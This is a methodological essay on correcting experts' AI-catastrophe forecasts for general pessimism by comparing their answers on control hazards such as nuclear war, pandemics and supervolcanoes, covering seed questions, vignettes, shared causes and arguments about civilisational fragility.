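These tables compare different groups of experts. About 30 AI experts gave the AI figures, 13 nuclear experts gave most of the nuclear figures, and only 7 experts on biological risk gave the pathogen figures. People often specialise in a hazard because it worries them, so nuclear experts may give high figures for nuclear war for much the same reason that AI experts give high figures for AI. Subtracting one specialist gap from another doesn't show that the same people are pessimistic about both.

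The 44 experts from fields other than nuclear weapons are a better comparison because most of them were probably AI experts. Adjusting for their nuclear answers would remove 45% of the extinction gap. For catastrophe, experts from other fields and nuclear experts both gave a median of 8%, which would remove 40% of the gap. If nuclear war is an acceptable control, these medians therefore support removing at most a little under half of the disagreement. Because the tournament's individual answers are public, an analyst could replace this rough comparison with each AI expert's own answers on nuclear war.

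A question about food suggests a smaller correction. In a summary of the tournament's other results, Williams reports that experts and superforecasters both gave about a 6% chance that, by 2100, world production of the main crops would fall by at least 70% within three years. Most forecasters thought nuclear war was the likeliest cause. If the experts gave higher figures for any catastrophe, they should have done so here too. However, several teams cited the same 2022 study of how nuclear war would affect harvests, which may have brought the two groups' estimates closer together.

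Experts also gave higher figures for at least one good outcome. Their median chance of a self-sustaining space colony by 2100 was 12.5%, compared with the superforecasters' 3%. That gap is 1.53 units, nearly as large as the gap on AI catastrophe. The experts may have been readier to give high figures for strange events, whether good or bad. They may also have expected faster technological progress, which would be a reason to give higher figures for both space colonies and AI catastrophe.

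### Questions with known answers

To correct a whole panel's estimates for being too high or too low, an analyst needs control questions with known answers, because they can then measure each error against the truth instead of the panel's average.

Suppose the members of Marta's panel typically say 3% for several unpleasant events whose real frequency is 1%. Their answers are too high by 1.12 log-odds units. If the same error affects their AI answers, the panel's typical 5% for AI should be 1.7%, and Marta's adjusted 9.4% should be 3.3%. This correction changes the overall level of the panel's estimates as well as the spread among them.

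The difficulty is in assuming that the same error affects AI estimates. *Some notes on probability judgement* (Navarro, 2025) discusses a YouGov survey that asked what share of Americans belonged to various groups. About 1% have a household income over $500,000, but the median guess was 19%, an error of 3.1 log-odds units. Pessimism is unlikely to explain this error. When people don't know a small number, they often guess something closer to the middle of the scale. A correction of that size would lower the public's 2% estimate for AI extinction to 0.09%, but nobody knows whether people make the same error when they estimate the chance of an unprecedented event.

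Known-answer questions should therefore include neutral facts as well as bad outcomes. If people overestimate both equally, they probably have trouble with small numbers. If they overestimate bad outcomes more, gloom may explain the difference. The answers should also be hard to recall. In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani put the chance of a magnitude-7 eruption this century at about 1 in 6. Such an eruption would be a tenth the size of a supervolcanic one. Few people outside volcanology are likely to know the 1-in-6 estimate, which rests on a physical record of past eruptions.

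#### Seed questions

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), also uses questions whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. Cooke called them seed questions, and they come from the experts' own field. For each question, an expert usually gives a low, a middle and a high estimate, chosen so that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low estimate, 45% of being between the low and middle ones, 45% of being between the middle and high ones, and 5% of being above the high one. The model gives more weight to experts whose results over many questions are close to these proportions and whose ranges are narrow.

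Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions and usually guesses too high. Four of the true values fall below the expert's low estimates, four between the low and middle ones, and two between the middle and high ones. This expert's calibration score would be about 0.006. A second expert, whose middle estimates were too high five times and too low five times and whose ranges contained every true value, would score 0.55. If their ranges were equally narrow, the second expert would get about 90 times as much weight as the first.

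Cooke's model therefore reduces a biased expert's influence instead of correcting the bias. This suits an analyst who wants a single combined forecast, but it would discard Marta's views on AI because of a fault that an adjustment might fix. An analyst could also use the seed questions to estimate the size and direction of each person's error. For the tournament's participants, the Forecasting Research Institute's 38 resolved questions could serve as seeds. Both uses assume that performance on the seeds carries over to the AI question, so they face the same objection as short-range track records.

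#### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes give everyone the same invented cases to judge. Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (2004), using surveys about political influence in China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. The respondents also rated invented people with different amounts of influence. The Mexicans had more say than the Chinese when their self-ratings were compared with their ratings of the invented people.

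A vignette for disposition could describe an invented hazard and ask for a probability:

*Engineers on an inhabited planet plan to drill into a kind of gas reservoir that nobody has opened before. Two of the twelve engineers think the gas could kill most of the population. Leaks from other kinds of reservoir have killed dozens of people, and workers sealed each one within a week. What is the chance that this project kills more than 10% of the population?*

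If Ruth says 20% and her panel typically says 5%, her excess is 1.56 log-odds units. She can't have private information about the vignette's planet, so this excess is better evidence of disposition than a high figure for nuclear war would be. The vignette could also state how well the planet's societies had recovered from past disasters, which would reduce the influence of beliefs about how fragile civilisation is on Earth.

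King and colleagues' method needs two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignette and the real question. It would fail if Ruth took greater care over real dangers than over a story. The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the story the same way. Some readers might read the drilling as a parable about AI, and their views on AI would then influence the control.

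### A recommended battery

Nobody has tested a set of control questions for AI forecasts, so the list below is a proposal based on the problems above. All respondents should answer every question.

| Question | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2100 | The figures to adjust |
| Supervolcanic catastrophe by 2100 | Separate from AI, with an uncertain death toll |
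| Natural pandemic catastrophe by 2100 | Requires judgement about how far to depart from history |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2100 that AI neither starts nor worsens | Has no agreed base rate |
| Magnitude-7 eruption by 2100 | Bad outcome with a published rate |
| Share of US households with incomes over $500,000 | Neutral fact that tests the handling of small numbers |
| Earthquake killing at least 50,000 people within ten years | Bad but likely, since there were five between 2004 and 2023 |
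| Confirmed discovery of life beyond Earth by 2100 | Strange but not a disaster |
| Two vignettes about invented hazards | Everyone has the same facts |

The main adjustment should use the supervolcano, pandemic and nuclear questions. The vignettes would help check whether a high average on those three comes from beliefs about the real world. The questions with published rates would test whether the panel's estimates are too high or too low overall, and the earthquake question would help distinguish gloomy people from those who avoid extreme numbers. If the AI figure being adjusted is for extinction, the three main controls should be about extinction too.

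All the probability questions should use the same format, with examples that range from common events to extremely rare ones. In a large sample, the analyst could instead randomly assign half the respondents to percentages and half to odds, then compare each person only with others who used the same format. The analyst should vary the order of the questions, because thinking about an AI catastrophe might raise people's estimates for whatever comes next, and repeat a few questions a month later to measure noise.

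Existing surveys nearly match part of this design. RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards*, for example, covers AI and the five other dangers in its risk assessment. If the same respondents gave probabilities for all six, researchers could use their answers to estimate intercepts, though they should probably leave climate change out of the average.

Engineered pandemics and climate change are still worth asking about, to see how much including them would change the adjusted figure. But the analyst should choose the main controls and publish the list before seeing any answers. Otherwise, the analyst could choose natural hazards to keep the AI experts' figure at 3%, or nuclear war to bring it close to the superforecasters' figure.

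## What goes wrong when AI and the control hazards share real causes?

When AI and the control hazards share causes, the adjustment removes part of what a person believes about AI, and it usually lowers the figures of the people most worried about AI. Someone who thinks AI will help terrorists build pathogens has a good reason to give a high figure for pandemics, but the intercept model treats that high figure as a sign of disposition. Choosing the controls before seeing any answers doesn't prevent this.

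A view about AI or the world can get into a control answer in four ways.

| How the view gets in | Example | Control answers of someone who holds the view | Their adjusted AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises the other hazard | AI helps terrorists make pathogens | Higher | Too low |
| A common driver raises both | Great powers go to war | Higher | Too low |
| The control question contains AI | "Catastrophe from any source" | Higher | Too low |
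| AI lowers the other hazard | AI speeds up vaccines, or kills everyone first | Lower | Too high |

The errors are reversed for people who hold the opposite view. A forecaster who thinks AI will be useless to terrorists gives a lower figure for pandemics and so looks like an optimist, and the adjustment raises their AI figure. The errors in the top three rows therefore make real disagreements about AI look smaller, while the error in the bottom row makes them look larger.

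### How much could AI raise biological risk?

The best measurements of how much people's views about AI can change their estimates of other risks come from biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI.

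The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar. In log-odds, the rise is

*ln(0.015/0.985) − ln(0.003/0.997) = −4.185 + 5.806 = 1.62*

This is slightly more than the disposition of 1.5 units invented for Ruth. Suppose two more invented forecasters, Nadia and Tom, have the same temperament and disagree only about whether AI has reached this level. Nadia says 1.5% for the epidemic and Tom says 0.3%, their panel's typical answer. If this is the only control and the weight is one half, the model lowers Nadia's AI figure from 10% to 4.7%. If she also gives the panel's typical answers on two more controls and the weight is three quarters, the model lowers it to 6.9% instead. Both corrections are entirely mistaken, because Nadia's higher epidemic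 figure comes from her view of AI and not from her temperament.

Nadia would also have been right about the test. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model matched a group of top-performing virologists, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. The adjustment would have lowered her AI catastrophe figure because she was better informed.

A later survey suggests that the effect on people's answers is smaller. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes forecasts about a trial in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The 77 forecasters expected 27% of novices with access to language models to complete all three core tasks, compared with 12% of those with only the internet. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference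 between them was not statistically significant.

Before the later survey's participants knew the results, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' baseline. Yet AI had already passed the virology test that the earlier experts had said would raise the risk to 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But people may change their estimates much less than they said they would when AI reaches a benchmark, or they may not have heard that AI reached it.

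Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would be 0.7%, a rise of 0.85 units from 0.3% and about half the effect in the earlier study.

Both effects are small next to the differences between forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a gap of 5.3 units. If the answers follow a bell curve in log-odds, their standard deviation is about 3.9. If half the panel accepted the full rise of 1.62 units and the other half accepted none of it, that disagreement would account for only about 4% of the variance. So views about AI could badly distort the adjustment for a particular person like Nadia without explaining much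 of the spread in a whole panel, at least for a date as close as 2028. AI could matter far more by 2100.

The range of answers was much narrower in the second round, so some of the original spread must have come from something easier to change than temperament, such as missing information. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and may simply have moved towards the group.

### AI and nuclear war

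The evidence on nuclear war describes ways AI could raise the risk but, unlike the biology surveys, doesn't measure them. RAND warns that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend, or too much reliance on AI could make nuclear war more likely by escalating a conflict. Even without misalignment, commanders could trust software that mistakes an exercise for an attack. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has one chapter on AI in military decision-making and another on weapons of mass destruction.

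Forecasters take military AI seriously too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked them what might cause an AI-driven event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The most common answers were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. That threshold is far below the scale of a nuclear war, so the answers show only that forecasters have the connection in mind.

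Even a modest effect would matter to the adjustment. If a forecaster thinks AI doubles the chance of a nuclear catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the control answer rises by 0.70 units. But RAND reports that published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. Most of that disagreement must have other causes, so nuclear answers can still provide some evidence about disposition.

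### Drivers common to all the hazards

A shared cause can also raise the risks from both AI and the control hazards. RAND lists four factors that affect all six hazards it assessed: the pace and nature of technological change, the maturity of global governance, failures of human development that make societies less stable, and interactions among the hazards themselves.

New technology makes both pathogens and AI more dangerous, though it also brings vaccines and better monitoring. Weak governance leaves new technologies without rules, and RAND cites the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that countries coordinate poorly. Poverty and inequality can lead to conflict, which raises the risk of nuclear war, deliberate pandemics and misuse of AI. One disaster can also make another more likely. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, or leave countries unable to cooperate on deflecting an asteroid.

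The biology study shows how much a belief about governance can change a risk estimate. The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The two figures are 1.15 log-odds units apart. Someone who expects governments and companies to act will probably give lower figures for both epidemics and AI catastrophe.

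A shared cause can create worse problems than making two forecasters look alike. Hana and Luis, two hypothetical forecasters, disagree only about the chance of a great-power war.

| Catastrophe by 2100 (invented figures) | Hana | Luis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war | 30% | 10% |
| AI catastrophe with such a war | 20% | 20% |
| AI catastrophe without one | 5% | 5% |
| Nuclear catastrophe with such a war | 10% | 10% |
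| Nuclear catastrophe without one | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **AI catastrophe overall** | 9.5% | 6.5% |
| **Nuclear catastrophe overall** | 3.4% | 1.5% |

Hana's nuclear answer is 0.86 units above Luis's, but her AI answer is only 0.41 units above his, because war affects nuclear risk more than AI risk. Subtracting the whole nuclear gap lowers Hana's AI figure to 4.3%. This makes her look less worried about AI than Luis, although their only disagreement is about a war that would make AI more dangerous. Subtracting half the gap gives 6.4%, which removes the disagreement by bringing her figure almost exactly to his.

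Asking both forecasters for their estimates with and without a war would show that they agree about AI. This works when the shared cause is a definite event, but "weak governance" is much harder to define as a condition that everyone would interpret the same way.

RAND doesn't quantify the common factors, so an analyst can't calculate a correction from its list. Governance matters even for asteroids, because someone has to organise the deflection. It matters least for supervolcanoes, since RAND expects the risk to stay constant over the next decade and knows of no credible way to prevent an eruption.

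### Questions that already contain AI

A question about catastrophe from any cause is a poor control because the answer includes the risk of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked such a question in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The survey used the 2022 tournament's definition of catastrophe.

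The experts also gave figures for a catastrophe directly caused by AI, under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute published the figures without a scenario in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

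| Median expert, catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid minus slow, in log-odds | 2.53 | 1.65 | 1.69 |

The gap for 2100 is almost the same as the 1.62 units by which a more capable AI raised the biology experts' estimates. The questions and panels were different, so the match is partly luck, but it shows how similar the effects of disposition and beliefs about AI progress can be. A forecaster who expects rapid progress might say 10% for AI and 1.5% for an engineered epidemic, while one who expects slow progress says 2% and 0.3%. Subtracting the whole epidemic gap lowers the 10% to 2.1%, which mistakes a disagreement about how fast AI will improve for a difference in disposition.

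The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100 at 10% when given no scenario and 15% under rapid progress. The institute also divided each person's AI figure by their total. Among experts, the median share attributed to AI was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Those who gave higher shares argued that AI was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw substantial risks from sources other than AI.

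The gaps between the groups vary across bad outcomes. On another question in the same wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given much lower figures than experts for AI catastrophe. A reluctance among superforecasters to forecast bad outcomes of any kind would not explain both results.

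Suppose an analyst uses the total chance of catastrophe as a control, and two forecasters with the same disposition both put the chance of a catastrophe without AI at 5%. One adds 10% for AI and the other adds 1%, so their totals are 15% and 6%, a gap of 1.02 log-odds units. Subtracting that gap as if it reflected disposition would remove 42% of their disagreement about AI and lower the more worried forecaster's figure from 10% to 3.9%.

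#### What subtraction can recover

It is tempting to subtract the AI figure from the total and use the remainder as a control. If one person gives a total of 15% and an AI figure of 10%, the remainder is 5%. This is the chance of a catastrophe from other sources *and* none from AI. The chance of a catastrophe from other sources, whether or not AI also causes one, could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. If the two are independent, it is

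*1 − (1 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.10) = 5.6%*

The subtraction has to use each person's own answers, because subtracting one median from another doesn't generally give the median of the individual differences. Suppose three forecasters give totals of 12%, 15% and 16%, and AI figures of 10%, 3% and 15%. The medians are 15% and 10%, as in the survey's rapid scenario, and subtracting them gives 5%. But the individual remainders are 2%, 12% and 1%, and their median is 2%.

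Rounding can also make the remainder unreliable for people who attribute nearly all the risk to AI. Someone who gives 20% for any source and 19% for AI has a remainder of 1%. An answer of 19.9% for AI would make it 0.1%, a change of 2.3 units, and rounding that answer to 20% would reduce the remainder to zero.

Even a precise remainder may include deaths that AI helped cause, so it doesn't measure the risk in a world without AI. If an AI-assisted commander starts a nuclear war, forecasters may decide that AI did not directly cause the deaths and leave them in the remainder. The same problem affects lists of separate hazards. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, gave probabilities for various catastrophes each directly killing more than a million people in a year. Unless such a list has a rule about wars started by AI, two people who otherwise agree could put those wars in different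 rows.

Questions about AI can also include control hazards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts weapons and cyberattacks as an AI risk, and reports that experts put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from this risk above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. A forecaster who uses a category this broad could count the same AI-assisted attack under both AI and pandemics.

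### When AI makes other hazards less likely

People who expect very powerful AI may give *lower* figures for other hazards. RAND expects AI could help develop vaccines and detect and deflect asteroids, but could also spread the ability to cause pandemics. Beliefs about AI could therefore raise or lower a forecaster's pandemic figure. A forecaster who expects both effects could give an ordinary figure for pandemics while holding unusually strong views about AI, and the analyst would see no sign of either belief in that figure.

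AI could also cause extinction before another hazard could. Suppose forecasters all think nuclear war would have a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 if AI never did. Their answers to the nuclear question should depend on how likely they think AI is to cause extinction first.

| Chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Nuclear answer if AI comes first half the time | Nuclear answer if AI always comes first |
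|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the two causes are independent, and "half the time" means half of the cases in which both would have caused extinction. The effect is negligible for someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10%. For someone who puts it at 90% and expects it soon, the nuclear answer falls by 2.3 units.

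Asteroid and supervolcano answers would fall by about as much, because extinction can happen only once. With three controls and a weight of three quarters, the model would classify this person as a strong optimist and raise their AI figure from 90% to 98%. The remedy is to ask how likely each hazard would be to cause extinction if nothing else did so first. Using hazards that AI cannot influence does not help. The problem is smaller for catastrophe questions, since more than one catastrophe can happen in a century.

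### Asking about a world without advanced AI

AI has the least effect on the risks from supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, but disposition may also have little effect on people's estimates of those risks. Changing the questions about engineered pandemics and nuclear war to separate those hazards from AI is therefore worth trying.

A question could stipulate that advanced AI never arrives:

*Suppose that, for technical reasons nobody can overcome, AI never becomes more capable than it was at the end of 2024. What is the chance that, by 2100, a nuclear war kills more than 10% of humans within five years?*

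Forecasters need to be told that progress stopped for technical reasons. Otherwise, one might imagine a war that had destroyed the chip factories and raise their nuclear figure, while another might imagine a successful treaty and lower theirs. The date matters too, because "today's AI" already includes models that match virologists. The stipulation also has to last until 2100, because the expert panel's slow scenario describes progress only up to 2030, which leaves 70 years for AI to catch up.

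This wording is better than asking about nuclear catastrophes that AI neither starts nor worsens, as the battery in the previous section does. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 2% without advanced AI and 3% with it, and that AI plays some part in two thirds of the cases when it exists. Asked about catastrophes without AI involvement, this forecaster says 1%, because AI would have worsened some wars that could have happened anyway. If the panel's typical answer is 2%, the forecaster looks like an optimist by 0.70 units. Asked about all nuclear catastrophes, they say 3% and look like a pessimist by 0.42 units. They give the panel's answer of 2% only when the question stipulates that there is no advanced AI.

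Stipulations have their own weaknesses. Some people will ignore them, and asking people to forget about AI also reminds them of it. An anxious person may still feel anxious about AI when answering. Forecasters may also answer less carefully when the world is imaginary. Asking the same people with and without the stipulation would show how much difference it makes, but would lengthen an already long survey.

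Extra questions are easier to put to language models than to human forecasters. For *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models about catastrophe under different levels of AI capability. When each model assumed a frontier AI score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, or about 0.35 units. Asking the same models about nuclear war at each capability level would be a quick test of how much their estimates for that hazard depend on AI, though it would not show how a particular human had reached an answer.

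### Asking how much runs through AI

Another option is to ask forecasters what share of each control answer depends on AI, and subtract that share. If Nadia attributes 80% of her 1.5% for an epidemic to AI, the remaining 0.3% equals Tom's answer, so her AI figure stays at 10%.

Shares are ambiguous when a disaster needs several causes. Suppose an attack needs a determined group, help from AI and a company that sells DNA without checks. Removing any one of them would prevent the attack, so each is responsible for 100% of the risk. Asking what the figure would be without help from AI avoids this difficulty, but brings back the problems of imagining a different world. People can also easily use their answers to protect their AI figures, since anyone who attributes all their worries to AI will give low estimates for the control hazards and escape any downward correction.

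Breaking a hazard into stages may be more reliable than asking what share of it comes from AI. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters, covering the number of actors with the resources and intent to attack, their chances of technical and operational success, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths. AI might greatly improve the chances of technical success but affect intent less. An analyst could therefore use estimates of intent, or of how often a released pathogen would spread, as the controls. AI could still affect the later stages by improving vaccines, and a forecaster who especially fears terrorism would seem more pessimistic than they are about other things.

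### Letting related errors correlate

An analyst can also change the intercept model instead of the questions, by letting the AI and engineered-pandemic answers rise together for reasons other than the intercept. A high pandemic answer then counts as weaker evidence of disposition.

Suppose the only controls are supervolcanoes and engineered pandemics. The variance of the intercept is 1, and so is the ordinary error variance of each control. Views about AI add 1.5 to the error variance of the pandemic answer. Nadia's excess is 1.62 on pandemics and zero on supervolcanoes. The basic model estimates her intercept at 0.54 and lowers her AI figure from 10% to 6.1%. The flexible one gives the pandemic answer less weight:

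*intercept = (1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1.62) / (1 + 1 + 0.4) = 0.27*

Each weight is one divided by the corresponding error variance, and the extra 1 in the denominator produces the shrinkage. Her AI figure is now 7.8%, so the new model halves the error, but it still can't establish that her high pandemic answer came from her views about AI.

The analyst would have to estimate that extra variance from the panel. If AI answers correlate much more strongly with pandemic answers than either does with supervolcano answers, views about AI may be the reason. But a special fear of new technology would produce the same pattern, and that fear is part of what the adjustment is supposed to remove. Small panels also make the estimate imprecise. With 30 people, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14.

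The flexible model also needs at least one control hazard that shares no causes with AI risk. It can detect a cause that links AI risk to pandemics but not to supervolcanoes, though it cannot detect one that raises every answer.

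## What if a forecaster believes that civilisation is fragile?

The adjustment will then remove part of that belief's effect on the AI figure along with the effect of disposition, and answers about other hazards can't show how much. A forecaster may give high figures for pandemics, nuclear war and AI because they have concluded that societies collapse easily, coordinate badly or fail to recover, which are also reasons to worry about AI. Another may give low figures for everything because civilisation has already survived so much, and raising their AI figure would discard that reason.

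The possibility that a forecaster believes civilisation is fragile is the hardest objection to the method, because choosing better control hazards doesn't remove it. An analyst can ask about nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, but such a forecaster will expect civilisation to be fragile in that world too.

### The case for fragility

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones do some harm, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

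His main example is nuclear weapons. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. But when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that building a bomb would be difficult. If a bomb had required only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, small groups could have destroyed cities, and no government could have confiscated all the glass.

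Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

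Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis has no date attached, so a forecaster who accepts it still has to judge how much of the danger falls before 2100.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilisation could collapse without ever drawing a black ball, because useful technologies come to depend on one another. If a system needs all its N parts, and part i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the system fails is

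*1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)*

If a system depends on ten parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%. With a hundred parts, it is 63%. Such dependence can be hard to see. Carmakers had tried to protect their supply chains, but after the 2011 tsunami in Japan they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Companies also have too little reason to invest in resilience, because they don't bear the losses that their failure may cause many others.

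Manheim hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will become almost certain. He says this requires at least one critical system, such as agriculture, to keep giving up resilience for efficiency. Growth must not create so much abundance that resilience becomes cheap, and some failures must remain hard to foresee. For a failure to become a global collapse, people must also be unable to go back to simpler systems, and failures must spread or happen together. Someone who holds the view for these reasons should give it up if one of the conditions turns out to be false, which an analyst can test.

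### The case for robustness

The best evidence for robustness is that humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord points out that a species facing a 1% risk of extinction per century would almost certainly not have lasted that long. Its chance of surviving would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion. He concludes that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

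This argument covers only hazards that have been around all that time. One might extend it to undiscovered technologies by saying that if the world could be destroyed by something simple, that would have happened by accident already. Nielsen replies in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that accidents explore only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, and that people who understand physics or biology can search directly for the dangerous ones.

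The historical evidence on recovery is mixed. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and European civilisation survived. The diseases that Europeans brought to the Americas may have killed as much as 90% of the local population. Bostrom suggests that, for those societies, the European inventions that made the voyages possible could count as a black ball. Both disasters left other continents intact, so they are only a rough guide to recovery from a global one.

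Manheim himself gives examples of resilience. Engineers design computer networks to keep working when parts fail, and people often find ways around broken technology. He doubts that this will be enough, because designers prepare for the faults they expect and automation leaves fewer people able to improvise. A forecaster could reasonably give these examples more weight than he does.

Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the Friendly World Hypothesis. One version holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to develop capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if governance stays weak. He thinks disagreement over whether the world is friendly or vulnerable underlies many disputes about both AI and biological risk. If he is right, this one belief affects a person's forecasts for both hazards and accounts for some of the correlation in the 2022 tournament.

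### Do these beliefs leave a pattern?

Bostrom's argument and Manheim's should affect estimates for different control hazards. Bostrom's is about new technology, so someone persuaded by it has reason to give high figures for AI and engineered pandemics but not for supervolcanoes. Manheim's is about how badly a complex society copes with shocks, including supervolcanic eruptions, so someone persuaded by it could give high figures for every hazard, as a gloomy person would.

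Ord's own estimates resemble the first pattern. The table compares them with the tournament superforecasters' medians.

| Hazard | Ord | Superforecasters | Ord's excess in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.30 |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1.71 |
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 3.37 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 5.84 |

The comparison is rough because Ord estimated existential catastrophe over a century, which includes collapse without recovery and permanent dystopia, while the superforecasters estimated extinction by 2100. He also warned that each of his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. But the gap between his estimates and theirs varies far too much across hazards for a uniform tendency to give higher estimates to explain it. His odds are about a third higher than the superforecasters' for nuclear war and more than 300 times higher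 for engineered pandemics.

Ord gives reasons for the difference. He agrees with Carl Sagan that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom, and he notes that evolution doesn't select diseases for killing everyone, whereas a weapons programme or a cult might try to design one that does. A particular fear of new technology would produce the same pattern, so the table is evidence against general gloom but doesn't rule out an effect of disposition. It also shows how little we can learn from the method about one person with strong views. Subtracting Ord's whole excess on nuclear war would lower his AI figure from 10% to 7.6%, and subtracting his excess on natural pandemics would lower it to 2%.

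Ord's table also includes a 1 in 30 risk from *unforeseen* human-made dangers, about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. The Effective Altruism Forum user MichaelA expresses surprise at this in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Nobody can have evidence about a particular danger they haven't thought of, so a forecaster's estimate of this risk depends almost entirely on general beliefs and disposition. It is therefore a good measure of the two combined, but it can't be used to separate them.

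### How much of the intercept is belief?

An intercept is the sum of a person's disposition and general beliefs, and an analyst should subtract only the disposition. If Marta's belief that civilisation is fragile is relevant to AI risk, it is one of her reasons for saying 20% and should stay in the figure. If it isn't relevant, and she has reasoned consistently, it never raised her AI figure, so subtracting it would make the adjusted figure too low.

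Her control answers show only the combined effect of her disposition and her belief about how fragile civilisation is. The hierarchical model estimated her intercept at 0.88 units and Felix's at −0.95, and the results depend on how much of each intercept comes from belief rather than disposition.

| Share of the intercept that is belief | Marta (originally 20%) | Felix (originally 1%) |
|---|---|---|
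| None | 9.4% | 2.6% |
| Half | 14% | 1.6% |
| All | 20% | 1% |

More control questions would not help. Suppose disposition and general beliefs are unrelated, with variances τ_D² and τ_B² across the panel. The weight on Marta's average excess becomes

*weight = kτ_D² / (k(τ_D² + τ_B²) + σ²)*

where k, the number of controls, and σ² have the same meanings as before. As k grows, the weight approaches τ_D²/(τ_D² + τ_B²), which is the share of the intercept's variance that comes from disposition. The control answers can't reveal that share, just as the tournament's correlation could not. If Marta answered hundreds of control questions and her average excess stayed at 1.18, the possible figures would run from 7.1% to 20%. This range is *wider* than the one in the table, because the extra answers remove the need for shrinkage and so allow a larger correction.

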